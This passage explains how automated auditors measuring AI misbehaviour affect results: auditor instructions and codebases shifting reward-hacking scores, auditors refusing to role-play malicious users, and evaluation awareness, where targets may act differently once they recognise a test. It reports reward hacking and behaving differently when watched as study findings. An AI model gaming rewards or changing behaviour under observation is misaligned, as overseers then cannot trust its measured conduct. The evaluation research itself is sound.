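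The auditor's instructions and materials also affected the results. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, records of Grok 4.5's behaviour on a related test, Grok's reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. The records came with a short summary of that test, and the summary alone produced most of the increase. Information about how to provoke the behaviour apparently helped the auditor much more than information about what Grok had done before. The records had no such effect when the researchers described reward hacking in different terms.

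Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on had the opposite effect. With Grok 4.5 as auditor, DeepSeek's reward-hacking score fell from 3.9 to 1.8 and Grok's from 4.8 to 1.3. In another set of scenarios, a library of codebases lowered scores in three of the four auditor-target pairs.

Giving every target the same starting instructions removes only some of the auditor's influence. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of GPT-4.1 using the same 1,500 starting instructions for each, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Their average scores ranged from 2.82 to 3.04. But the auditor responded to what each version did, so the conversations could still diverge. Differences this small might also change with another auditor.

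An auditor can also fail to produce a measurement. *ANCHOR* warns that auditors asked to play malicious users often refuse or fail to provoke harmful behaviour, which makes the target look safer than it is. Slater and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether targets would follow harmful instructions. The service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had a codebase to work with, so the researchers had to leave its audits out of that analysis.

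### Recognising a test

A target may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike observer interference, this does not require the target to respond to the auditor's moves. An artificial-sounding opening message could be enough to trigger it, just as a description of the partner changed contributions in the first round of the public goods game.

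Slater and colleagues had their judges rate the target for signs that it recognised the test, and most ratings were at the bottom of the scale. This makes recognition a less likely explanation for the differences between auditors, but does not rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without showing it in its output.

The judges also rated how realistic each audit seemed. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor for reward hacking, adding the codebase raised the average rating from 6.8 to 8.3 with DeepSeek as the target and from 6.3 to 7.5 with Grok as the target. Reward hacking fell sharply in these same audits. Slater and colleagues suggest that targets may cheat less when a task seems real, or that the codebase may have led the auditor to build less tempting situations.

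A more direct experiment would give the target the same opening message with and without a clue that the conversation is a test, and compare its first replies. Any consistent difference would have to come from the clue, because the auditor would not yet have responded to the target.
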